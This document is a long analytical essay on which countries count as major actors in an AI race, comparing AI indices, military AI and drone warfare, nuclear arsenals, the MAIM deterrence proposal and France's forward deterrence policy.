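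India's position varies much more. Fattorini and colleagues placed it with Britain in a fairly stable middle tier between 2017 and 2023. The 2021 edition of the Chinese index put India in the lowest of four tiers, along with Russia and 20 others, according to 证券时报's *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (2026). South Korea and Britain were in the second tier, and even Luxembourg was in the third.

### Looking for a cut-off

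Analysts sometimes draw the line between major and minor actors at a large gap in the scores. In the Chinese index for 2025, the largest gap among the top three comes after second place, with China about 18 points behind the United States but 20.5 ahead of the next country. That supports the usual idea of two AI superpowers. In Stanford's ranking, the largest gap comes after first place, with China 42 points behind the United States and only 15 ahead of India, so this method would put the United States in a group by itself.

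Other indices do not have the same top two. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. It scored the United States 87.03 and second-placed Singapore 84.25, according to IBTimes Australia's *Top 10 Countries With the Best AI Technology in 2026* (2026). Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks China first and the United States tenth. It acknowledges that the United States dominates frontier AI and compute, but it aims to measure who can turn AI into productive capacity while keeping control of the infrastructure. The United States therefore stays first under different weights in Stanford's index, but can lose that place in an index that measures something else.

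Below the top three, scores are so close that they offer little basis for a cutoff. On 2024 data, AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) lists South Korea in fourth place with 17.24 and Canada in tenth with 15.56. With gaps this small, a single volatile indicator can affect a country's rank. In the Chinese index, Britain's score for venture capital jumped by nearly 35 points in 2025. If all 41 indicators had equal weight, that would add about 0.85 points to its total. A total gain of that size in Stanford's ranking would have lifted Canada from tenth place to seventh.

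The gaps between scores also depend on the scaling method. Min-max scores stretch the distance between an exceptional leader and everyone else, while ranks make each step the same size on every indicator. A gap after second place can show that the leaders are unusual by some measure, but not that the third country is too weak to affect the race. Judging that requires a test from outside the index, such as whether the country hosts a frontier developer or could interrupt the supply of chips.

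Russia is 28th in Stanford's ranking based on 2024 data, just below Italy. None of the 42 indicators in the 2024 version measured the military use of AI, so no choice of weights could have given Russia credit for its drones.

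## Military use of AI

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, select targets, steer vehicles, organise supplies, and attack or defend computer networks. Autonomous weapons are only part of military AI. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, defines them as weapons that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control.

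A country can be good at military AI without having a leading AI developer. Software that recognises a tank in a video can run on a cheap chip inside a drone, and training it takes far less compute than training a frontier model. It does need battlefield footage and frequent updates as the enemy learns to fool it, and a country at war has plenty of both. Armed forces must also work out how to use what they buy. *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Clapp, 2025), gives the example of the tank, which first appeared in the First World War but reached its full potential only with the blitzkrieg of the Second. Britain built the first tanks, but Germany used its own to overrun France in 1940.

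The United States has the leading developers but can be slow to use what they make. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the American armed forces for buying new technology too slowly and for their "slow and incomplete application" of lessons from modern battlefields. Frontier developers probably give their home country a bigger advantage in cyber operations and intelligence analysis than in other military uses, because armed forces can use a general-purpose model for this work with few changes.

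### Spending, programmes, weapons, combat and exports

Defence spending is the easiest measure to find. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), puts world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025, of which the United States, China and Russia spent just over half. A state's military budget limits how many weapons it can buy, but it indicates little about the state's use of AI. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion and Saudi Arabia $83.2 billion, yet few analysts would call them equals in drone warfare. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, so Ukraine's figure understates the resources available to its army.

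Declared programmes are the strategies, targets and budget lines that governments announce for military AI. They bear more directly on military AI, but governments often announce more than they deliver. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The request was larger than the military budget of Israel or South Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), all but $1 billion of it depended on a separate one-off spending bill, as did another $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called such a bill "not an option". By early September the House of Representatives had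 approved only the $1 billion, and neither chamber had finished its work on the budget. The group's funding would grow about 240-fold if Congress approved the full request, and a little over fourfold if it approved only the $1 billion.

Even the full amount would not measure AI spending. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, quotes a Pentagon official who said the money would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Human pilots control many unmanned vehicles by radio.

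An analyst can count the systems that armed forces have in service, which avoids giving credit for plans, but it is hard to decide which systems to include. Israel's Harpy drone finds and attacks enemy radars by itself, circling over an area until it detects one and then diving into it. But it dates from around 1990, and following radar signals does not require modern AI. A count of autonomous weapons therefore includes some old, simple machines and leaves out software that only advises a human commander.

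Use in combat is the best evidence that a system works, because an enemy is trying to make it fail. But it is a poor basis for comparing countries, since some have not fought a war recently. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so a ranking by combat experience would put it far below Ukraine, though few American planners would conclude from this that China's military AI is weak.

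Arms exports show that foreign buyers are willing to pay for a country's weapons. All Israel News' *Israel becomes world's 7th largest arms exporter, surpassing the UK* gives SIPRI's figures for 2021 to 2025, in which the United States had 42 percent of the market, France 9.8 percent, Russia 6.8 percent and Israel 4.4 percent. These shares cover all major arms, so a sale of fighter jets raises a country's share much more than a sale of small drones. Export rankings also understate the skill of a country that needs all the weapons it makes for its own war.

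### Haner and Garcia's five leaders

The best-known academic list of leaders in military AI comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (Haner and Garcia, 2019), which named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in autonomous weapons. The paper looked at whether each actor intended to develop such weapons, at its general capacity and record in building advanced automated hardware, and at its expertise in AI software.

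The United States did well on all three. It had a larger defence budget than the other four combined, the most AI companies, and plans to spend about $18 billion on autonomy in weapons up to 2020. China had an annual defence budget of about $250 billion and a government that could press companies to hand over technology, but it had only a fifth as many talented AI researchers as either the United States or Europe.

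Russia qualified as a major actor mainly because of its stated intentions. Haner and Garcia cited Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, and a target of making 30 percent of Russian combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030. Russia's military spending on AI was only about $12.5 million a year. Clapp later described a similar target of automating 30 percent of military equipment by 2025. Such targets are weak evidence of a country's future capabilities.

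South Korea qualified as a major actor because it led in one type of weapon, the automated sentry gun. The South Korean company DoDAAM had developed the Super aEgis II, a turret that Haner and Garcia described as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously, and had sold it to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. South Korea also had a defence budget of $41 billion and more industrial robots relative to its size than any other country. It had a strong reason to use machines, since its falling birth rate will leave the army short of recruits.

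The EU qualified because of its members' combined resources. Its members, which then included Britain, had the world's second-largest total defence budget, at $281 billion. Together they also had the most AI publications, the second-most AI patents and the largest pool of AI researchers. But they disagreed about autonomous weapons. France, Germany, Sweden, Italy and Britain were developing autonomous military systems, while Austria had joined the campaign to ban "killer robots". The EU's place on the list therefore depended on its members pooling their expertise through the new European Defence Fund, which they had not yet done. Haner and Garcia thought that this could make the EU the dominant competitor.

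Israel is the most surprising omission, since it had been building weapons like the Harpy for decades. The most likely explanation is size, because total defence budgets and national totals of patents, papers and researchers favour larger countries. Based on SIPRI's figures, Israel's military spending in 2016 was about 60 percent of South Korea's in real terms. But size does not fully explain the choice, because Russia made the list with a tiny AI budget, and Israel had a much stronger record of producing working weapons.

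### The seven countries chosen by PAX

In April 2019, a few months before Haner and Garcia's article appeared, Slijper and colleagues chose seven states that they described as among the most heavily involved in developing AI, particularly for military purposes: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. The first five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other two have hostile neighbours. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, Frank Slijper said he could not think of a state they had missed, but added that "there's always a number eight".

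PAX campaigns against autonomous weapons and wanted governments to agree on limits, so it made sense to study the governments ordering the weapons, which in Europe are national governments. Haner and Garcia were more interested in what Europe could build if it combined its efforts, so they had reason to count the EU as one actor. The choice most affects Germany and Sweden, which count towards the EU's place on Haner and Garcia's list but are missing from PAX's.

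| Country | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | World rank | Haner and Garcia's list | PAX's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 1 | yes | yes |
| China | 336 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Russia | 190 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Germany | 114 | 4 | as part of the EU | no |
| Britain | 89.0 | 6 | as part of the EU | yes |
| Ukraine | 84.1 | 7 | no | no |
| France | 68.0 | 9 | as part of the EU | yes |
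| Israel | 48.3 | 11 | no | yes |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 13 | yes | yes |
| Turkey | 30.0 | 18 | no | no |

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, named only the United States, China, Israel and South Korea as the most prominent developers of fully autonomous weapons. South Korea is thus on all three lists, but PAX found that its best-known weapon, the Super aEgis II, was not fully autonomous. The gun tracks targets by itself, but an operator must enter a password and then give a manual command before it can fire. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC that the original version had an automatic firing system, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake.

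The South Korean company DoDAAM evidently had the technology for an autonomous weapon when it introduced its gun turret in 2010, so South Korea deserves credit for capability. It deserves less credit for using autonomous weapons, because the turret's buyers did not want the gun to fire by itself.

### How the lists have aged

The United States and China still belong on any such list. Haner and Garcia cited a forecast that the world would spend $16 to $18 billion a year on autonomous weapons and military AI by 2025. The American request for a single office in 2026 was about three times that amount, though it covered much besides AI. Comparable figures for China do not exist. Clapp mentions analyses suggesting that the Chinese armed forces may invest as much in AI as the Pentagon, or more, but calls their research budget a "black box".

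Analysts counted Russia as a major actor because of its targets and speeches, and they turned out to be right, though for reasons that had little to do with either. Russia lost large numbers of aircraft and armoured vehicles after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has since moved towards buying cheaper weapons in large quantities, and that a rapid expansion in its use of drones has partly made up for those losses. Its military spending almost doubled in real terms between 2016 and 2025.

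The case for counting the EU as a major actor has weakened most. Britain, which had accounted for close to a fifth of the $281 billion, left in January 2020. The pooling that Haner and Garcia hoped for has been modest. Clapp found that the EU and its members spend €14.4 billion a year on military research and development, about a ninth of the American total, and that each state tends to follow its own priorities. Two members account for over 80 percent of spending on defence research and technology. The European Defence Fund reserves only 4 to 8 percent of its annual budget for new and disruptive technologies, including AI.

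The European activity that looks most like competition comes from national governments and private companies. France announced in 2024 that it would redirect €2 billion of its defence budget to AI by 2030, and set up a military AI agency with €300 million. Helsing, a German company that makes AI software for weapons, raised €450 million the same year. Listing France separately, as PAX did, now looks better than listing the EU, as Haner and Garcia did, though PAX would have to add Germany, whose military spending has more than doubled since 2016.

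South Korea remains a strong arms producer, and SIPRI ranked it tenth among arms exporters for 2019 to 2023. But it has not had to test its systems in a major war, and in seven years the countries that have done so have gained considerable experience that it lacks.

### Ukraine, Israel and Turkey

Ukraine would not have counted as a major actor in 2019 under Haner and Garcia's criteria. Its military spending in 2016 was only about $5 billion in today's prices, a sixteenth of the 2025 figure. It is also not among the seven countries that Microsoft lists as making AI models. Yet Clapp describes the war there as an "AI war lab" and the first international conflict in which both sides have developed and used military AI. The self-targeting drones on both sides are one result of that development.

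Ukraine has also influenced how others organise their forces, although it hardly appears in AI rankings. In 2024 it made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the United States, the world's leading AI developer, to set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star general, and that Ukraine's drone service partly inspired the idea.

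This makes Ukraine a major actor in military AI, but one that depends on foreign suppliers. Its forces have relied on Starlink, an American company's satellite network, for critical communications, and its manufacturers have used many Chinese parts. It spent 40 percent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025, a level no country can sustain for long. Its lead in experience may also fade fairly quickly once the fighting stops, because methods of jamming and evading drones change within months.

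Israel does well on nearly every measure except size. Besides the Harpy, Slijper and colleagues list the SkyStriker, an attack drone that flies itself to targets an operator has chosen, and self-driving vehicles that patrolled the border with Gaza. Israel's share of world arms exports rose from 3.1 percent in 2016–20 to 4.4 percent in 2021–25, putting it ahead of Britain. Its military spending has more than doubled since 2016 and is now slightly above South Korea's.

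Israel has also used AI in war on a large scale. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, reports that a system called Lavender has helped the Israeli army select targets since the start of the war in Gaza in 2023. Lavender is not a weapon, so a count of autonomous weapons would miss it, even though it may have affected more decisions to kill than any armed robot. As recently as October 2018, speakers at an Israeli defence industry conference had said that AI was in its infancy and would not be safe for critical missions for a long time. Israel's military use of AI gives it a better claim than the EU to a place among the five.

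Whether Turkey counts as a major actor depends on how closely an analyst ties drones to AI. Its Bayraktar TB2 became famous when Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020 and Ukraine used it against Russian columns in 2022, and dozens of countries have bought it. The newer TB3 can operate from a ship, and SIPRI shows one taking off from the Turkish vessel *Anadolu* during a NATO exercise in 2026. Turkey achieved this with a defence budget smaller than Canada's. But a human crew on the ground flies the TB2 and decides when it fires, so its success shows that Turkey can build and sell cheap, effective aircraft but is much weaker evidence of skill in AI.

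A smaller Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, is closer to an autonomous weapon. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used it, and that it could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, though many news stories called this the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve every attack. On this evidence, Turkey is a major actor in drone warfare and a possible one in military AI.

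### Secrecy, sales claims and civilian models

The dispute over the Kargu-2 is typical, because outsiders can seldom tell how much a weapon does by itself. A drone can look the same whether software or a distant pilot is steering it, and its manufacturer can change how much the software controls with an update. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that many weapons described as autonomous have been under remote control, with some help from AI. Brookings (2020) makes a similar point about China, where weapons may be uncrewed and partly automated without having much "intelligence".

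Sellers have a motive to exaggerate autonomy because it makes a product sound advanced. Armed forces often have a motive to understate it because it raises awkward legal questions. The Israeli army, for instance, has described Lavender as merely a database for cross-checking intelligence. Slijper and colleagues relied on public information and declined to draw conclusions from the apparent levels of autonomy and human control in the systems they described. That was sensible, but it means their list can identify the active states without showing which were ahead.

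Budgets are not much easier to verify. Russia classified about 79 percent of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 percent in 2024, according to SIPRI. Clapp cites estimates that China's real defence spending is 40 to 90 percent above the published figure. The United States publishes much more, but its public totals also exclude classified programmes. A ranking based on open sources will therefore tend to favour countries that disclose more, as counts of planned data centres did.

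Civilian AI creates a different problem because it can strengthen an army without appearing in any military budget. The Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI was about $1.8 billion in 2024, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute for 2026. Armed forces can benefit from AI companies' spending by becoming their customers. Clapp describes a partnership between OpenAI and the American defence company Anduril to improve defences against drones, and another between France's Mistral AI and Helsing.

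Strong AI developers help a country's military, as long as the companies cooperate. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Amazon and Microsoft continued to work on the project, so Google's withdrawal did not stop it. A country with only one capable developer would be in a weaker position.

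Armed forces can also use models from other countries. They could adapt the best Chinese open-weight models on private computers without telling the developer. This would give them a model close to the frontier, though their government would have no AI programme for analysts to count.

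## Nuclear weapons and the power to stop a rival

Some analysts consider nuclear weapons when deciding which states are major actors in an AI race, even though the weapons don't help a country develop AI. They reason that a country far behind in AI may still be able to stop the leader, or at least refuse its demands, if it can threaten nuclear war.

That threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. States usually try to secure it by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on trucks. If an enemy could destroy all of a state's weapons in a surprise attack, the state would have much less to bargain with. The argument for counting nuclear weapons in an AI race runs as follows:

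1. A state that gets far enough ahead in AI could threaten the survival or independence of other states.
2. Those states would want to stop its AI programme in time, or to resist its demands afterwards.
3. A state with a second-strike capability can do this at less risk, because the leader cannot attack it without expecting nuclear retaliation.
4. Such a state therefore has a say in the race that an unarmed state lacks.

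*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it can undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A rival that wants to prevent that advantage must therefore attack before the leader in AI finishes the system. The rival might choose a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the leader would not respond with full-scale nuclear war.

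The value of a nuclear arsenal is hard to judge because it depends on whether the weapons would still work against a superintelligent rival. A state that relies on them to resist the rival assumes they would, while a state that attacks the rival's programme early fears they would not. An unsure government may want both options, but if the fear is correct, its arsenal loses value as the rival advances.

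### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version of the argument in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. In their account, no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because a rival that succeeded could dominate everyone else and one that lost control of its system could endanger them. States would sabotage such projects, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from racing ahead.

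Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates this as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. It would then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent, and the other two about 60 percent each if the earlier ones hold:

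0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Someone who thought China only half as likely to attack would get about 13 percent.

Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, covert sabotage of data centres, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the United States. Only the last two require nuclear weapons, and Iran had none when it attacked Amazon data centres in the Emirates. For the other four, a nuclear arsenal mainly protects the attacker, because the victim has to limit its retaliation.

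Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but expect it to slow AI progress, not halt it permanently. They add that deterrence could become more dangerous if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because it would then depend entirely on threats to fire missiles. Nuclear-armed states would gain influence relative to everyone else, but they could use it only by risking a catastrophe.

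Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommended MAIM as the safest feasible way for the United States and China to develop advanced AI slowly and together. Delaney points out that a government that agreed might build its data centres in remote places, where rivals could attack them with less loss of life, and keep security loose enough for rivals to see what was happening inside. A government determined to win would instead move training underground or spread it over many sites. A rival's power to stop the leader therefore depends partly on how vulnerable the leader chooses to make its data centres.

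### Superpowers and middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, is more doubtful about nuclear threats from middle powers. Its model assumes that a lead in AI research helps the leader pull further ahead. Without international coordination, either one superpower achieves permanent dominance, the losing superpower launches an attack, or humans lose control of the AI. An attack is likely only if the losing side can tell that it is losing, either because progress is easy to predict or because the leader has failed to hide its programme.

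In this model, middle powers generally cannot compete with the superpowers or force them to stop. Those that control supply chain chokepoints could cause delays, but the superpowers would probably develop their own supply chains within a few years. Those with large nuclear arsenals could try to deter dangerous AI development, but the paper calls the resulting deterrence "exceedingly shaky". The red lines would be unclear, since AI progress has no obvious equivalent of an army crossing a border. The only penalty for crossing one would be nuclear war, so a state such as France would have to decide which training run justified risking a nuclear strike on its own cities.

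The paper predicts that some middle powers will instead make what it calls a Vassal's Wager, allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. The wager would succeed only if that superpower reached superintelligence first, kept control of it, avoided a major war, and then respected its allies' independence when nothing obliged it to.

The judgement that red lines would be terminal is convincing for nuclear threats alone, but less convincing for nuclear-armed states, because they usually have other weapons too. Britain or France could begin with cyberattacks and escalate from there, making clearer at each step what they would not accept. But they would run out of such steps sooner than China would, and would then face the choice the paper describes.

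Forethought gives nuclear weapons a more modest role. In its essay, it expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can in the meantime, including a second-strike capability, though "the point isn't to use it". Middle powers would use their leverage to demand that the United States design superintelligence to refuse to help any government crush them. Forethought also suggests giving allies kill switches for American data centres, so they could respond if Washington cut off their access to frontier AI.

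This plan doesn't require a middle power to decide in advance which training run would justify a war. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, three of the allies the essay refers to, have no nuclear weapons to keep. Forethought also expects the allies' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so they would need to make their demands early, when the danger may still seem remote.

### Observing progress and believing threats

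A state can stop a rival in time only if it knows how far the rival has got. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show the model inside it. Delaney replies that China could probably follow American work through espionage, because American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to prevent it, but he concedes that it is harder to predict what an unprecedented system will do. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could be well informed about American work and still react too late.

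The leader could also enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet or drone, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew they would never fire. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because radar can detect a drone over Poland much more easily than a spy can detect a dangerous training run.

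Even a clear threat may be hard to believe. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme and decided against it, although China did not yet have a bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the United States and China, the leaders in AI, have second-strike capability, which protects them from attack just as it protects a state that wants to stop them. This is probably the biggest weakness in the case for counting nuclear weapons when identifying major actors.

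Recent wars, however, provide some evidence that states can sometimes carry out limited attacks on a nuclear-armed enemy without starting a nuclear war, as MAIM requires. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, report that Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, reducing the fleet from around 67 to about 60. In May of that year, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Neither attack led to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its attack also shows that an arsenal doesn't stop weaker states from fighting back.

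### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Advanced AI might also weaken the forces that make nuclear threats possible. A simple formula shows what it would have to achieve:

warheads that arrive = warheads ready to use × share that survives the first strike × share that gets through defences

Suppose AI helped an attacker destroy 95 percent of an enemy's warheads and intercept half of the rest. Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, so about 45 would still arrive. France had 280, so seven would arrive. North Korea would land one or two, even if all of its roughly 60 warheads were ready. The percentages are invented, and real ones would differ greatly between submarines and airfields. But this example shows why a large arsenal is a better safeguard against a technological surprise, and why an attacker would have to stop nearly every warhead in any of the larger arsenals.

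In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat AI's effect on nuclear deterrence as central to what the AI race is about. If AI undermined deterrence, one state might be able to coerce all its adversaries. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers for the attacker to destroy, or it might help build a missile defence that let nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that states could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney is sceptical too, because an attempt to disable every launcher at once might leave dozens of warheads usable.

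Submarines are a particular concern because states keep them for decades. OpenAI considers a future in which AI brings a century of progress in military science every decade. At that pace, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, military science would be fifty years past what planners expected at the end of its life. Britain would be especially exposed to a breakthrough in detecting submarines. It promises to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and if only one were at sea, a rival that found it could destroy the most secure part of Britain's deterrent.

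Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of such a breakthrough could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the breakthrough never came. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AI development could make relations between the major powers more stable.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

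Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states, but deterrence depends on having the weapons. The table shows these estimates alongside Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models and Microsoft's list of countries with a model among the world's top 200. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

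| Country | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Deployed warheads | Notable AI models, 2025 | Model in the top 200, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | not listed | no |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 50 | yes |
| China | 620 | 34 | 30 | yes |
| France | 290 | 280 | 1 | yes |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 1 | yes |
| India | 190 | 12 | not listed | no |
| Pakistan | 170 | few or none | not listed | no |
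| Israel | 90 | few or none | not listed | yes |
| North Korea | 60 | few or none | not listed | no |

Russia is the strongest case for the nuclear criterion. It has more usable warheads than any other state but is not a contender in frontier AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival, because it cannot otherwise compete. Katzke and Futerman's analysis supports this. They think a state may hold back from attacking if it believes it can win the race itself, and China can still hope to catch up. Russia's forces would also be hard to eliminate, because it has about 1,600 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines.

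It is less clear what Russia could achieve with its nuclear weapons. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it repeatedly hinted at nuclear war to discourage Western governments from arming Ukraine. They sent weapons anyway, although they held back some of the most powerful for months or years and kept their own troops out of the fighting. A Russian threat against American AI might similarly make Washington more cautious without making it stop.

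China is the rival in most discussions of MAIM, but its nuclear position is much weaker than Russia's. It stores most of its warheads separately from their launchers and may have deployed only about 34. This is changing. China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and American officials believe its submarines now patrol almost continuously. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. China's chips, models and developers would make it a major actor even if it had no nuclear weapons.

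France and Britain have arsenals of similar size, but France is in a better position to refuse American demands. It designs its own submarine-launched missiles, while Britain uses the American Trident missile and is developing its next warhead in parallel with an American one. A British threat against an American AI programme would therefore depend on weapons that the United States helps to maintain. Britain could more credibly threaten Russia or China.

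India could threaten only one of the two leading AI powers with nuclear weapons. It is developing missiles that can reach all of China, but it has none that can reach the United States. It may recently have begun to send a submarine on patrol with about a dozen warheads. Many lists of major actors include India, but usually because of its population, software industry and market.

Pakistan has nearly as many warheads as India but is on hardly any list of major actors in the AI race. It built its arsenal to deter India, its missiles cannot reach the United States, and China is its closest military partner. Its best claim to influence is its alliance with Saudi Arabia, which plans some of the world's largest AI data centres. The two countries signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025, and Pakistan's defence minister suggested its nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis.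 He also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact.

North Korea is a harder test than Pakistan because its intercontinental missiles can probably reach American cities. Yet it has not won large concessions from the United States, and it is still under UN sanctions twenty years after its first nuclear test. Its weapons make an invasion very risky but give it little power over American decisions, and using them to destroy data centres would probably end the regime. Pakistan and North Korea show that nuclear weapons alone do not make a state a major actor.

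Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, which makes explicit nuclear threats awkward. The case for counting it as a major actor depends on its AI industry and its use of AI in war.

Analysts regularly list Japan, Germany and South Korea as major actors even though none of them has nuclear weapons. They do so for other reasons, such as South Korea's position in memory chips. The lack of nuclear weapons does matter if the list is meant to identify states that could resist a dominant AI power. All three rely on American nuclear protection, so they would struggle to defy the United States if it led the race.

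### French weapons and Europe

France has been the only nuclear-armed member of the EU since Britain left in 2020. If its weapons protected the rest of the EU, an analyst might credit the bloc as a whole with some of the influence that comes with them.

French policy has moved in that direction. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced what he called "forward deterrence". The Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* identifies four changes: France will add warheads for the first time since 1992, stop disclosing how many it has, allow temporary deployments of nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries, and work more closely with European partners on deterrence. The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* reports that Macron has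 also asked whether the survival of France's closest partners could be at risk without affecting France's own vital interests.

Some of this has already begun. In July, a German air base near Cologne temporarily hosted a French Rafale jet of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, according to *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (Höller, 2026). France signed a framework agreement with the Netherlands on 2 December and agreed on another with Denmark the next day. *France, Netherlands Announce Stronger Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists ten partners: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden. Britain and Norway are outside the EU, so the group, including France, has only nine of the EU's 27 members.

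None of these partners can decide whether France uses its weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) reports that Macron ruled out sharing the decision with any other country. AP's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026) quotes Florian Galleri, an expert on nuclear deterrence, who sees a contradiction in this because collective defence requires joint planning. According to Libnanews' *Nukleare Abschreckung*, the agreement with Denmark contains no automatic guarantee and does not define when a threat to Denmark would endanger France's vital interests, so France would judge that for itself.

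In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Together they have about 515 usable warheads, compared with China's 620. But each government still controls its own weapons, and Britain is no longer in the EU.

French nuclear weapons could make it riskier for Russia, and perhaps for a future AI superpower, to coerce France's neighbours. They are much less likely to give Europe the power to stop an American AI programme. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the success of forward deterrence depends on continued American nuclear protection through NATO. If the German government wanted to threaten American data centres, it would need the French president to make the threat, while most of Europe still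 relied on the United States for its defence.

An analyst should therefore count the arsenal as France's and give Europe at most partial credit, only for resisting coercion. Even that could change after the French presidential election in spring 2027, for which Marine Le Pen's far-right party leads the polls. According to The Jerusalem Post, the French government designed forward deterrence to be acceptable to her party too, which gives the government another reason to keep the weapons entirely under French control.

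## Who is trying to win, and what

A nuclear arsenal or a stock of chips is evidence of what a state could do, but not of what it wants. Most criteria for major actors measure only capability. Haner and Garcia were an exception, and included Russia largely because of its stated aims.

A list of competitors needs some test of intent, because a state can't compete for something it isn't trying to win. But to be a major actor, a state only has to be able to change the course or outcome of the race. The Netherlands isn't trying to build superintelligence, yet a Dutch decision about ASML's machines could delay someone who is. Intent alone also doesn't make a state a serious competitor. Russia, for example, has had ambitions in AI for years but still has no frontier developer.

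### What counts as an arms race

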